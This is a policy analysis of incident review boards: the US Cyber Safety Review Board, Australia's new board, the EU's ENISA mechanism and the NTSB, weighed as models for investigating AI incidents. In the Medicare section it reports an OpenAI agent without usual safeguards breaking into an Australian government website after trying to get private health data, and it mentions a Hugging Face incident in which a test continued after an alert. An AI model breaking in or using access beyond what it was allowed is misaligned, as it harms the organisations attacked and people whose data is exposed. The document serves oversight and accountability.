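The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created to examine serious cyber incidents, could only ask companies for help, whereas the regulators who investigated Cruise could take away its permits. The board still got enough evidence to publish a report that severely criticized Microsoft in April 2024. In January 2025, the government dismissed all of the board's members in the middle of another investigation.

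### How a review worked

Russian state hackers slipped malicious code into software made by SolarWinds, an American company, and used it along with a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal information from federal agencies. In response, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. It required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up the board and have it review the SolarWinds campaign first.

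According to ProPublica, cybersecurity specialists had been asking for decades for a counterpart to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates plane crashes. An executive order could not create one, because only Congress can provide the money and the subpoena power.

DHS put the board inside its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The board's 15 members, eight from government and seven from the private sector, were unpaid and had other jobs. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* lists Robert Silvers, a senior DHS official, as chair and Heather Adkins, a vice-president at Google, as his deputy. DHS's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) gives a budget of $3.2 million and seven full-time support staff. But ProPublica reported that the board had no full-time staff or dedicated funding, perhaps because ProPublica did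 not count CISA employees who worked for the board.

The charter and a list of frequently asked questions, CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), describe how a review was supposed to proceed:

1. The president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director ordered it. The board could not choose its own cases.
2. Members disclosed their financial interests, and DHS ethics lawyers decided who had to stand aside. A member could not take part in a review of an employer's products or those of an employer's competitor.
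3. The board asked companies, agencies and researchers for briefings and documents. Anyone outside government could refuse.
4. Members voted on the report. A simple majority was enough, and dissenters could attach a report of their own.
5. The report went unaltered to the president. The government could then publish a version with redactions.

The board could publish an organisation's non-public information only with that organisation's written consent. This gave companies a power much like the one OpenAI had over the report by METR and Redwood Research. The White House also had to waive its privilege before the board could publish anything, so in principle it could have kept an embarrassing report secret, but it let the board publish all three reports it completed.

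| Subject | When the government ordered the review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, a Russian espionage campaign | May 2021 | No review |
| Log4j, a flaw in widely used software | February 2022 | Report in July 2022 |
| Lapsus$, a hacking group | December 2022 | Report in August 2023 |
| Microsoft Exchange Online, a Chinese espionage campaign | August 2023 | Report in April 2024 |
| Salt Typhoon, Chinese-linked hacking of US telecommunications networks | Under way by January 2025 | Unfinished |

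### Log4j and Lapsus$

Log4j is free software that programmers build into other programs to record what those programs do. In late 2021 researchers found a flaw in it that could let attackers into computer systems around the world. The board found no significant attacks on critical infrastructure that used the flaw, warned that it would remain a problem for a long time and made 19 recommendations.

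Companies were happy to help the board because the flaw affected thousands of organisations and few of them were under investigation for their part in it, according to *Written Testimony of John S. Miller* (Miller, 2024). Miller testified on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for 80 large technology companies. Some of its members wanted to offer their views but had trouble reaching the board.

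The group Lapsus$ broke into companies and government bodies and extorted them. Its methods included SIM swapping, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to the criminal's phone and then receives the victim's security codes. The board recommended that the Federal Communications Commission act against SIM swapping. In November 2023 the commission adopted new rules, and its chairwoman said it was following the board's recommendation.

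This is the clearest practical result of the first two reviews. CISA also pointed out that attackers were still targeting Log4j in December 2023. The board had correctly predicted this, but the continued targeting suggests, if anything, that many organisations had not followed its advice.

Neither report impressed specialists much. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a cybersecurity company for small businesses, told senators that the recommendations amounted to updating software and using better login checks, which people in her field already knew to do. Miller questioned the choice of Lapsus$, because several federal agencies already published reports on hacking groups.

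About 100 organisations took part in the two reviews, a good turnout for a board with no power to compel anyone. But this was a fairly easy test of voluntary cooperation, because the organisations the board needed were mostly victims or users of somebody else's faulty software. In the Microsoft review, however, the company with most of the evidence was also the one whose mistakes had let the hackers in.

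### What Microsoft told the board

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

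The hackers got in with a stolen signing key. When somebody logs in to an email account, Microsoft's systems issue a digital pass and sign it with a secret key to prove it is genuine. Anyone with the key can forge passes. Microsoft had created the stolen key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked two years later. Because of a separate flaw, passes signed with it also opened business and government accounts.

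The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. Its security staff had built an alarm using detailed logs that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department had neither the licence nor the logs, and Microsoft gave it only some of the internal records it requested. Microsoft first told Commerce that the hackers had taken its data on June 21, but logs Microsoft supplied later showed that they had had access since June 6. Hugging Face had recovered its own evidence, but Commerce had to rely on Microsoft to find out what had happened to its email.

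The board heard from 20 organisations, including the affected departments, the FBI, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft's main cloud competitors. Microsoft gave it briefings and written answers, and the board thanked the company for its "full cooperation".

The board's report was still mostly Microsoft's own account. Dozens of its footnotes identify the source only as "Anonymized". The others attribute Microsoft's evidence to meetings with the board, written answers and public posts, and none of them cites an internal email or an interview with a named engineer. The board depended on Microsoft's cooperation, and the company could stop answering questions at any time. By contrast, the law firm that Cruise hired could go through the company's internal messages because Cruise wanted its permits back.

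The board never learned how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know. The company assigned a team to each of 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key as it was being made and that someone had broken the encryption with a quantum computer. Nine months after the discovery, it still had no answer. It suspected a link to the same group's 2021 break-in through the computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, but it had no specific evidence.

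A subpoena would not have helped the board learn how or when the key was stolen, because Microsoft didn't have the logs that could have shown this. The board recommended that cloud companies record all access to such keys, and keep the records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. An AI board would face the same difficulty if a developer had already deleted the transcripts.

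### The verdict on Microsoft

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Much of its case concerned Microsoft's failure to replace old keys. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process caused a major outage. It had not finished building a system to replace them automatically, and it had no alarm to tell staff that a key was too old. Any one of these measures would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023.

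The board also faulted Microsoft for failing to detect the theft before a customer did, and for another serious break-in, by Russian hackers, that the company disclosed in January 2024. That break-in was outside the board's scope, so the board could note what Microsoft had announced but could not investigate it.

The boldest of the 25 recommendations concerned Microsoft's management. The board wanted the chief executive and directors to publish a plan for reform with specific dates, and to consider delaying new features until security had improved. An engineering report on a faulty key would probably not have recommended either. Neither OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident nor METR's contains a comparable judgement on OpenAI's management.

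The evidence for the technical failures is better than the evidence for why they happened. The board inferred Microsoft's priorities from the company's decisions, which is reasonable when so many of them point the same way. But the board's report quotes no internal discussion in which somebody weighed the risk of keeping old keys against the burden of replacing them.

Part of the verdict also depended on information from Microsoft's competitors. The board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and for several of these controls it cites meetings with Google, Amazon and Oracle. Each company had a commercial reason to describe its own systems favourably. The board doesn't describe testing their claims, though it did recommend that CISA check every year which of the recommended practices the big providers follow.

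Microsoft accepted the findings, at least publicly, and said it would carry out all of the board's recommendations, ProPublica reported. In his post *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who had represented the National Security Agency on the board, said he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to improve its basic security. He wrote this within days of the report's release, so it is not evidence that the report caused that effort.

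### The public statement that Microsoft corrected late

On September 6, 2023, Microsoft published what it presented as the results of its main technical investigations. It said that one of its systems had crashed in 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump, which wrongly contained the key. According to Microsoft, staff then moved the dump to a less secure network, where the hackers probably found it.

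Microsoft soon realised that this was partly wrong, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November 2023 but left the public post unchanged.

The board kept asking when Microsoft would correct its post. The company said early in the review that the errors were "not material". In a written answer, it said that describing how it was considering updating its public statements would reveal legally privileged information. On March 5, 2024, it promised an update in the near future. It added a correction to the post a week later, shortly before the board's report, which is dated March 20.

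The board disagreed that the errors were immaterial. Customers who believed that Microsoft had found the cause would also believe that it had fixed the vulnerability. In fact, nobody knew how the hackers had got the key, or whether they had taken others.

This is the best evidence that an outside body can improve a company's public account without legal powers. Although the board could not order Microsoft to correct its post, it could tell the public that the company had known about the error for months. Microsoft might have corrected the post anyway, but the timing makes that hard to believe. METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to press OpenAI in this way.

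A subpoena would not have overcome the privilege claim, since companies can generally withhold privileged material from subpoenas too. Microsoft deserves some credit, because if the board followed its charter, the company must have agreed to let it publish these unflattering replies.

### Competitors and officials on the board

At a congressional hearing after the report came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said it was a mistake for the board to include competitors of a company under review. He warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had.

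The rules already covered the most obvious conflict of interest. Adkins, the Google executive, had recused herself from the Microsoft review, as had two other private-sector members. ProPublica also counted three government members who recused themselves and whose agencies sent replacements. CISA mentioned only four recusals in a January 2024 draft, and it isn't clear why the counts differ. Twelve people took part in the review, eight of them federal officials.

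Smith's objection still has some merit. Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins as deputy chair for the review, had co-founded CrowdStrike and been its chief technology officer. CrowdStrike sells security products that compete with Microsoft's, and it was one of the 20 organisations that briefed the board. DHS's lawyers had cleared all twelve participants, but outsiders could not see the lawyers' reasoning.

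The technology companies could not agree on a solution. According to Miller, some wanted to keep industry members because security firms see attacks that nobody else does. Others worried about giving a few companies an advantage. One suggested that officials choose the incidents and a more mixed group analyse them. Others suggested that only federal employees carry out the reviews. Miller also wanted companies to know in advance which members would be judging them, and to be able to ask for a member's removal.

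Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, later argued that people in the industry might "curry favor" with CISA's director to get a board seat and investigate their competitors, MeriTalk reported. Case-by-case recusals would not fix this conflict. Garbarino added that neither Congress nor the public could see how CISA chose members or decided on recusals.

Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was more worried about the board's federal officials. He doubted that a board on which they held a majority would hold agencies responsible for their own failures. Federal agencies run many of the systems that hackers break into, and are supposed to defend the others. CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency each gave evidence to the Microsoft review and had an official among its twelve members. The report criticises the government's security standards for cloud services, but barely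 criticises how those agencies handled the break-in.

Both problems would probably be worse for an AI board. Most of the people who best understand how the most advanced models behave work for a few competing developers or have recently left them. Governments also run tests that can go wrong, as the AI Security Institute's did in July 2026.

### The SolarWinds review that never happened

The board never carried out its first assignment, a review of SolarWinds. Silvers told ProPublica that others had already studied SolarWinds closely, and that the board should look at incidents with more left to learn. Log4j was also more urgent in early 2022, because attackers could still exploit the flaw. CISA's published criteria partly support him, since they include whether others have already analysed an incident at length. But the president had chosen SolarWinds by name, and it is odd for a department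 to overrule him because it thinks other incidents have more to teach.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, at first agreed that the board had not done what the order required. In a draft study, it recommended that DHS tell the board to review SolarWinds. DHS replied that this would duplicate earlier work and that the order's 90-day deadline had been unachievable. The auditors then described the requirement as "fully implemented".

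The auditors accepted two other documents in place of the missing SolarWinds report. One was the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. The other was a National Security Council review that is not public. The auditors had not read that review, but they had interviewed people who worked on it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, objected that a secret report could not help people working in security as a detailed public one would have.

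ProPublica's own reporting shows what a public review might have found. A whistleblower said Microsoft had long known about one of the flaws the hackers used and had refused to fix it because the company put profit ahead of security. None of the government's reports on SolarWinds identified or interviewed this person.

Wyden thinks that real oversight could have prevented the 2023 break-in. DHS disagrees, arguing that the two attacks were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have revealed the gaps the board found later. Nobody can prove either view. But Miller told senators that SolarWinds was partly an attack on the systems that establish who a user is, and the same kind of system failed in 2023. A review in 2022 could at least have drawn attention to how Microsoft managed those systems.

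It might also have missed the whistleblower. An investigator who relies on a company's cooperation mostly hears from the people whom the company sends.

Wyden suspects that DHS avoided the subject because the board would have had to document serious negligence by the government. No direct evidence supports this, but DHS had failed to detect the attack and also helped decide whether its own board would examine it, so the suspicion was bound to arise. Writers in Lawfare who seem to have helped set up the board admitted that "we should have provided much clearer standards" for what it should review.

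### The argument over subpoenas and full-time staff

In January 2024, during the Microsoft review, senators asked three witnesses how to improve the board. The hearing transcript, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2024), covers most of the arguments that would come up again about a board for AI.

Wheeler wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators and the power to issue subpoenas. She said the real answers are often "about three layers deeper" than what companies provide, and recalled a lawyer telling her to shut up while she was trying to stop a data leak. But she did not want the existing board to have subpoena power, because industry members could use it against competitors and officials could use it to regulate companies outside the normal process. In her written statement, she expected that an independent board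 would rarely need to issue subpoenas (Wheeler, 2024).

Miller opposed the idea for three reasons. Congress had recently passed a law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, and he thought it was too early to say what information the government would still lack. CISA depended on companies to share information voluntarily, and subpoenas could make them treat the agency as an opponent. And it would look bad for a board with industry members to subpoena one of their competitors, even if those members had no vote on the subpoena.

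The third witness, Trey Herr, studied cybersecurity policy at the Atlantic Council, a think tank. In response to the first point, he compared an incident report under the new law to the label on a tab in the senators' briefing folders, and said the board needed the pages behind the tab. He also thought companies had less to fear from a board that could not punish anyone.

Herr is right about incident reports, which would not have shown the board why Microsoft stopped replacing its keys. Miller's point about cooperation is harder to dismiss. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily and received a harsh report, and its president then warned that others might not cooperate. Any board that relies on voluntary cooperation could discourage it by doing its job well, which is a good reason to hold subpoena power in reserve.

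The witnesses also disagreed about staffing. Wheeler compared the board to a plane crash inquiry run by the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta Air Lines, all of whom have other work to do. Silvers defended the part-time model to ProPublica, saying a new agency would be "exceedingly expensive", take years to build and draw scarce specialists away from the rest of government. Herr preferred a core of full-time members, with part-time experts and substitutes for anyone who had to stand aside. He warned that a board whose members had no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it investigated.

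DHS had already published its own proposal in April 2023. *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would make the board permanent, give it its own staff, and let it start a review itself if two-thirds of its members agreed. The board would first have to request information without a subpoena. If the response was inadequate, the federal members alone could approve a subpoena by a two-thirds vote, and a court could punish anyone who ignored it.

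The bill gave companies a good reason to cooperate before that point. Regulators could not take action against a company based solely on what it had volunteered, and plaintiffs could not use its submissions in court. These protections did not cover evidence the board obtained by subpoena or a company's original records, and plaintiffs could still demand those records in the usual way. The board's reports would also be inadmissible in lawsuits for damages.

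This was a sensible compromise for companies, but it did much less to address the government's own conflicts. Government bodies, and their employees acting officially, would have been exempt from the subpoenas. The board would also have stayed inside DHS, whose secretary would have picked its members and released its reports. Such a board could have compelled Microsoft to hand over documents about SolarWinds, but not the agencies that failed to notice the attack.

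With subpoena power, the board could have obtained internal messages about old keys in its Microsoft review, and testimony from the engineers who knew about the keys. After the Hugging Face incident, a board with that power could have obtained testimony from OpenAI's on-call staff. A voluntary board could probably have interviewed them only if OpenAI agreed.

No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the bill by the time ProPublica wrote about it in 2024.

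### The dismissal

In January 2025, as President Trump's second term began, DHS dismissed all of the board's members. They were still reviewing the Salt Typhoon intrusion into American telecommunications networks by a Chinese-linked group. According to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), four Democratic senators later wrote that the review "was effectively terminated on January 20, 2025".

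DHS said it was trying to cut costs, but the members were unpaid, so removing them can't have saved much. The charter put the whole cost of running the board at $3.2 million. Garbarino's concerns about conflicts of interest would have been a better reason to change the board, but he asked DHS to review the board's structure before reviving it, and that did not require abandoning an investigation halfway through.

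The board existed under an executive order and a charter that the secretary could end at will. This let Biden set it up quickly, but it also made it easy for the next administration to dismiss its members and shut it down without a vote in Congress. A company that expects the investigators to be gone after the next election has less reason to answer their questions promptly.

DHS had still not announced any new members by November 2026. Under the old charter, CISA's director would appoint them, but CISA had been without a leader since January 2025 (Rosenzweig, 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*). In November 2026, two House members, one from each party, introduced a bill to create a new board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

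The bill came during a series of outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Officials had not tied any of them to hackers, and it is uncertain whether the old board would have investigated them, since it had never reviewed an accidental failure. Without the board, the organisations mostly investigated themselves. Microsoft wrote its own account of its outage. The aviation agency investigated its nationwide halt to departures jointly with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing a new router at one of the sites where the problem seems to have started.

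## Cyber review boards in Australia and the European Union

In May 2026, about fifteen months after the US government dismissed its cyber review board, Australia appointed its own. The Australian board can order companies to hand over documents, and a minister can't dismiss its members at will. The European Union's arrangement is weaker, because its cybersecurity agency can review a serious incident but has to rely on voluntary help. Neither appears to have completed a review by early December 2026, so they can be judged only on the laws behind them. Australia has already had an AI incident that would have suited its board, but the government reviewed that incident itself.

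### How an Australian review starts

The Record's *Australia launches cyber review board modeled on version disbanded in US* describes the Cyber Incident Review Board as a successor in spirit to the American one. Unlike the US board, it has its own legislation, which parliament passed in November 2024. Information Age's *Australia's first Cyber Security Act becomes law* reports that Greens senator David Shoebridge called the legislative process "extraordinarily rushed", although his complaint about missing protections concerned companies that report ransom payments.

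Under Australia's *Cyber Security Act 2024*, four parties can refer an incident to the board: the minister, the National Cyber Security Coordinator (who coordinates the government's response to major incidents), an affected organisation, or any board member. An Australian company in Hugging Face's position could therefore request a review itself, whereas the US board could review only incidents the government chose.

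The board then has to decide whether the incident is important enough to review. An incident can qualify if it seriously threatened Australia's stability, defence or security, involved new or complex technology the country needs to understand, or was of serious public concern. An AI agent breaking into a government website could easily qualify, but a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice probably could not, because the board handles only cyber security incidents.

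No review can begin until the incident and the immediate response are over. The chair must also postpone any review that would interfere with an Australian investigation or court case over a crime or another breach that carries a fine. This protects prosecutions, but it could delay a review for years in the most serious cases. The act doesn't let the board order a company to preserve its records in the meantime, so a developer could delete its transcripts at the end of their retention period before anyone asks for them.

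The minister must also approve the terms of reference, which set the review's scope, and any changes to them. This power is the main threat to the board's independence, because the same minister is responsible for the government's cyber security policy and may not want its failures examined closely.

The law partly addresses that concern. It guarantees the board "complete discretion" in its work, apart from the approval of terms (Australian Government, 2024). It also requires the government to publish each year how many times the minister refused to approve terms, but not the reasons or the names of the incidents. A refusal in July 2026 might not become public until after June 2027. If a minister quietly negotiated narrower terms and then approved them, that would not count as a refusal.

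### The members

The minister appoints the chair and between two and six other standing members for terms of up to four years. The Australian Government's *Cyber Security (Cyber Incident Review Board) Rules 2025* (2025) require them to be eligible for a secret-level security clearance and to have a background in law, cyber security, government, auditing, crisis management or one of several other fields.

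The board can also appoint an Expert Panel of part-time specialists and choose some of them to help with each review. This resembles the mix of permanent members and outside experts that Trey Herr recommended to US senators, except that this board's standing members can keep their other jobs.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Cyber Incident Review Board established* names the board's first seven members. Five run security at large organisations: Telstra, Boeing Australia, NBN Co, Toll Group and SA Power Networks. The other two are a professor of cyber security and a partner at the law firm Allens. The chair is Narelle Devine of Telstra, the country's largest telecommunications company.

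The board's seven members are well qualified to investigate an ordinary hack. None of them works for an AI developer, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in an AI case. But none works for an organisation that tests AI models either, so the board would need its Expert Panel to interpret an agent's transcripts. Home Affairs was still inviting applications for the panel in mid-2026.

A member of Australia's board with an interest in a case must declare it and stay out of the discussion and the decision, unless the other members agree otherwise. In the US, government ethics lawyers decided whether a member had to stay out. Australia's method is quicker, but members must judge the conflicts of colleagues they will work with for up to four years.

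The rules on dismissal are better, because the minister can remove a member only for a listed reason, such as misbehaviour, incapacity, bankruptcy, undeclared interests or missing three meetings in a row. A new government could not dismiss the whole board on its first day, as the Trump administration did, and would need parliament to abolish it. A government could still weaken the board more slowly, because the minister writes the rules on dismissal, decides whether a member's outside work is a conflict, and could leave seats empty when terms end.

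### From a request to a fine

The board has to ask for evidence before it can demand any.

| Stage | What happens | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The chair asks in writing for information or documents | Nobody, though the chair can ask companies, government bodies and officials |
| Notice | The chair orders an organisation to produce documents that the chair has already requested, and allows at least 14 days | Organisations involved in the incident, but not federal or state bodies or their staff |
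| Penalty | A court can fine an organisation that ignores the notice up to 60 penalty units | Any organisation that received a notice |

The fine is tiny for a large developer. A penalty unit, the standard measure for Australian federal fines, was worth A$330 before an inflation adjustment due in July 2026, so 60 units came to A$19,800. Courts can generally fine a company up to five times the stated amount, which would be A$99,000. At the revenue rate Fortune reported for OpenAI in December 2026, about $50 billion a year, the company takes in that much in less than a minute.

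The fine does not grow with delay either, because parliament excluded these notices from the usual Australian rule that each day of non-compliance is a separate breach. California, by contrast, fined Cruise for each day of delay.

The low fine of A$99,000 matters less because a court can also order a company to comply with a notice. A company that disobeyed the order could be in contempt, which is much more serious than the fine. Such an order would work well against a company with offices and assets in Australia, but it would be harder to enforce against a developer that kept all its records and staff in California.

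The board's more serious weakness is that the chair can compel only documents. Nobody has to answer questions, and a developer does not have to let the board run its model. With these powers, an investigator of the Hugging Face incident could have demanded the June 27 alert and any messages about it, but could not have made OpenAI's on-call staff explain why they let the test continue. Messages can reveal a lot, as the lawyers who investigated Cruise showed, but they are less useful if the important conversation took place by phone.

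A company can also withhold documents whose release could harm national security, defence, foreign relations, an intelligence agency's capabilities, a law enforcement investigation or the administration of justice. If the government seeks a fine, the company does not have to produce evidence that an exemption applies, so the government has to rule them out. A developer that works with American intelligence agencies might try to claim the foreign relations exemption.

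Trade secrets are not on the list, so a developer could not refuse to hand over transcripts just because they would show competitors how it trains its models, as OpenAI could when it limited METR's use of them. Legal privilege is a bigger obstacle, because the part of the act about the board does not override it.

### What a company gets in return

Australia tries to reduce companies' fear of legal trouble by limiting what the government can do with the evidence they give the board. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, a similar limit on information that companies give the cyber coordinator was meant to promote "business confidence in sharing information".

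Neither the board nor other government bodies that receive a company's evidence can use it to enforce most laws against that company. Courts cannot admit it against the company in most criminal cases, regulatory cases or claims for damages. The main exceptions are prosecutions for lying to the board or obstructing it, coroners' inquests, and royal commissions, which are Australia's most powerful public inquiries. The chair can also issue a certificate that exempts the board's members, staff and witnesses from answering questions in court about a review.

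These protections apply to what the company gave the board. A regulator or plaintiff who obtains the same document another way can still use it. That is sensible, because otherwise a company could keep its most damaging emails out of every court by sending them to the board.

The protection against criminal cases is incomplete. The ban on using evidence for enforcement has an exception for criminal offences, so police might be able to follow up a lead from the board's files even if prosecutors could not show the document to a jury. The rule on court evidence protects the organisation that supplied the material but does not clearly protect an engineer whose messages are in it, so the engineer's own lawyer might still recommend silence.

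The board's report must not apportion blame, help anyone determine liability or identify a person without their consent. The board can still publish facts from which readers will draw their own conclusions. For example, it could report that a company had received two warnings before an attack and continued the test after both. It is less clear whether the board could call a company's security culture inadequate, as the US board did with Microsoft. A description of a bad management decision nearly always implies that somebody is to blame, so a cautious chair might leave it out.

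The Australian board has good control over what it publishes. It must show a draft to the minister and may show it to companies for comment. It has to consider their comments but does not have to accept them. It must then publish its findings, with a summary of the evidence behind them. The chair decides which sensitive information to remove, including commercial information if publishing it would be unreasonable. Unlike METR and the US board, the Australian board does not need a company's permission to publish the company's private information.

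The board puts the removed material and the reasons for each redaction in a second report, which it gives to the minister and the prime minister. The public is not given the reasons. The act also doesn't require the board to state whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR secured the right to state this about its own conclusions in its later work with Anthropic.

### The Medicare incident

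On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and it had already tried and failed to get private data from another health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

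OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after searching old runs. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until September 10, when it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the message until nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

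Both OpenAI and the government therefore had delays to explain. The board could have asked OpenAI for the agent's transcript and for internal messages from August and September, then ordered it to produce them if it refused. OpenAI had offered to provide supporting evidence, so it might have handed over the transcript voluntarily. The board would more likely have needed its powers to get messages about why the company waited four weeks. But it could not have compelled Services Australia to produce anything, because government bodies are exempt from its notices.

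The government instead gave the job to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). Its *Terms of Reference*, dated September 24, do not mention the board. They list the cyber coordinator and Services Australia as partners in the review, although both had been involved in the response. The review was to cover reporting rules, information sharing, penalties and the security of government systems. It had no specific instruction to find out why the agent broke in or who at OpenAI had known about it.

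On November 10, the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Ministers called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", which was fair, but the public could not read what the reviewers had concluded about the government's own response. The emails and texts came out on November 23 only because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

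There were reasons not to use the board. Ministers wanted quick advice about gaps in the law, and they got it in under seven weeks. A board review would have needed time for requests, notices and comments on a draft. The board was also only a few months old and may not have had its experts in place. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the effect on personal privacy as minor.

None of this explains why the board could not conduct a slower review afterwards. The incident involved new technology and caused serious public concern, so it seems to meet the legal test. A member of the board could still refer it for review, but the minister would have to approve the review's terms. The board must publish a notice soon after deciding to begin a review, and none had appeared by early December.

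One of the 18 recommendations was to explore protections for AI developers that disclose incidents, modelled on the existing limits on how the government can use such information. This suggests the government still thinks companies will share more if it promises not to use their evidence against them. The Medicare case only weakly supports that idea. OpenAI came forward voluntarily but took four weeks, and the released emails don't show whether fear of legal trouble caused the delay.

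### The European Union's review mechanism

The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, which took effect in February 2025, created a European Cybersecurity Incident Review Mechanism. ENISA, an existing agency that advises EU countries on cyber security, is responsible for the reviews. ENISA already has permanent staff, and there is no separate board for a new government to dismiss.

The European Commission or a network of national cyber authorities can ask ENISA to review a significant or large-scale incident. Unlike in Australia, a company that suffers an attack has no direct right to request a review. ENISA examines the threat, the known weaknesses that attackers could exploit and the steps defenders took, according to *Cyber Solidarity Act*, a summary by the law firm Roschier. It then sends the parties concerned a report with the lessons and, where appropriate, recommendations for improving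 the EU's response. It can publish a version without the confidential material.

ENISA works with affected organisations and the wider industry, but it cannot force a company to supply documents, answer questions or provide access to a model. Victims have good reason to help, since ENISA does not punish companies and its advice may prevent another attack. A developer whose own agent caused the incident has much less reason to volunteer its staff's messages or its training records.

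The mechanism's purpose is also too narrow for an AI investigation. If an agent under test in California broke into several European hospitals, ENISA could work out which software flaws it used, how far it got and whether the hospitals' countries had warned one another quickly enough. Those findings would help the hospitals, but they would not explain why the model attacked or why the developer had left it connected to the internet. The evidence on both questions would be in California. The EU AI Act gives other officials separate powers over developers.

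As of late 2026, ENISA does not appear to have published an incident review under the mechanism. According to EU Monitor, the EU must review the Cyber Solidarity Act itself by February 5, 2027. That will give lawmakers an early chance to ask whether anyone has requested an incident review and, if not, why.

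## The US National Transportation Safety Board and the companies it investigates

People who want a permanent investigator for AI incidents most often point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Unlike the cyber boards, it has hundreds of full-time staff, its own laboratories and nearly sixty years' experience with companies that know their products better than any outsider. But it borrows experts from those companies and sometimes struggles to control what they tell the public. President Trump has fired two of its board members since May 2025.

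### What the board can do

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and made it a separate agency in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, Congress reasoned that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" because the department regulates transport and an accident may expose the department's own failures. The US cyber board was never separate from the Department of Homeland Security in this way.

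The NTSB has to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with selected road crashes and serious accidents involving trains, ships, pipelines and commercial spacecraft. It does not need permission from a minister or company to investigate a plane crash. It determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent a repeat, but it cannot write safety rules or punish anyone for breaking them.

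According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency had 416 employees at the end of September 2025, down from 445 a year earlier, and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases and about 450 foreign ones each year. The president asked Congress for $187 million for 2027, including $42 million for a one-time move to new headquarters. The remaining $145 million is about 45 times the annual cost given in the US cyber board's charter.

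An agency that handled only a few serious AI incidents a year could be much smaller than the NTSB, which has 416 people, although it would need a lot of computing power. The NTSB completed 1,436 investigation reports in 2025, but its board members adopted only 18 of them and left the rest to staff.

The NTSB's investigation rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allow an investigator to enter the accident site, copy records, take away evidence and question anyone with relevant knowledge. If someone refuses, the board can issue a subpoena. It generally gets access to evidence and witnesses before other federal agencies do, except in cases of suspected crime.

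| | NTSB after an aircraft accident | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The board decides | OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions |
| Interviews | Anyone with relevant knowledge, by subpoena if necessary | Nine OpenAI researchers, with no power to compel others |
| Original evidence | The board can take it, and controls all testing and data extraction | OpenAI kept it and chose what to supply |
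| Confidential business information | The board can publish it to support a key finding, after at least ten days' notice to the company | OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not already public |

After an accident, the aircraft's operator must keep all relevant records, including internal memos, until the board permits their disposal. A similar rule would stop an AI developer from deleting transcripts on its usual schedule after an incident.

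The other rule lets a witness bring one representative, who may be a lawyer, to an interview. The representative cannot add to the testimony or argue for the witness's employer, and the investigator can remove one who tries. An engineer who dismissed an alarm may have different interests from the company, and this rule at least makes it harder for the company's lawyer to control the interview.

### Why companies join the investigation

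The NTSB cannot employ an expert on every aircraft, engine and train, so it uses the party system, in which it invites organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in an accident to supply technical experts. After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers of the plane and its engines, and the pilots' union. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, has a right to take part.

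The experts work in groups led by NTSB staff. Each group leader writes a factual report, the parties in the group check it, and the NTSB puts it in a public file called the docket. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the parties then cannot take part in the analysis or the writing of the final report. They can propose their own conclusions, but these also go into the docket. The board members decide on the final report at a public meeting, where the parties cannot speak to them.

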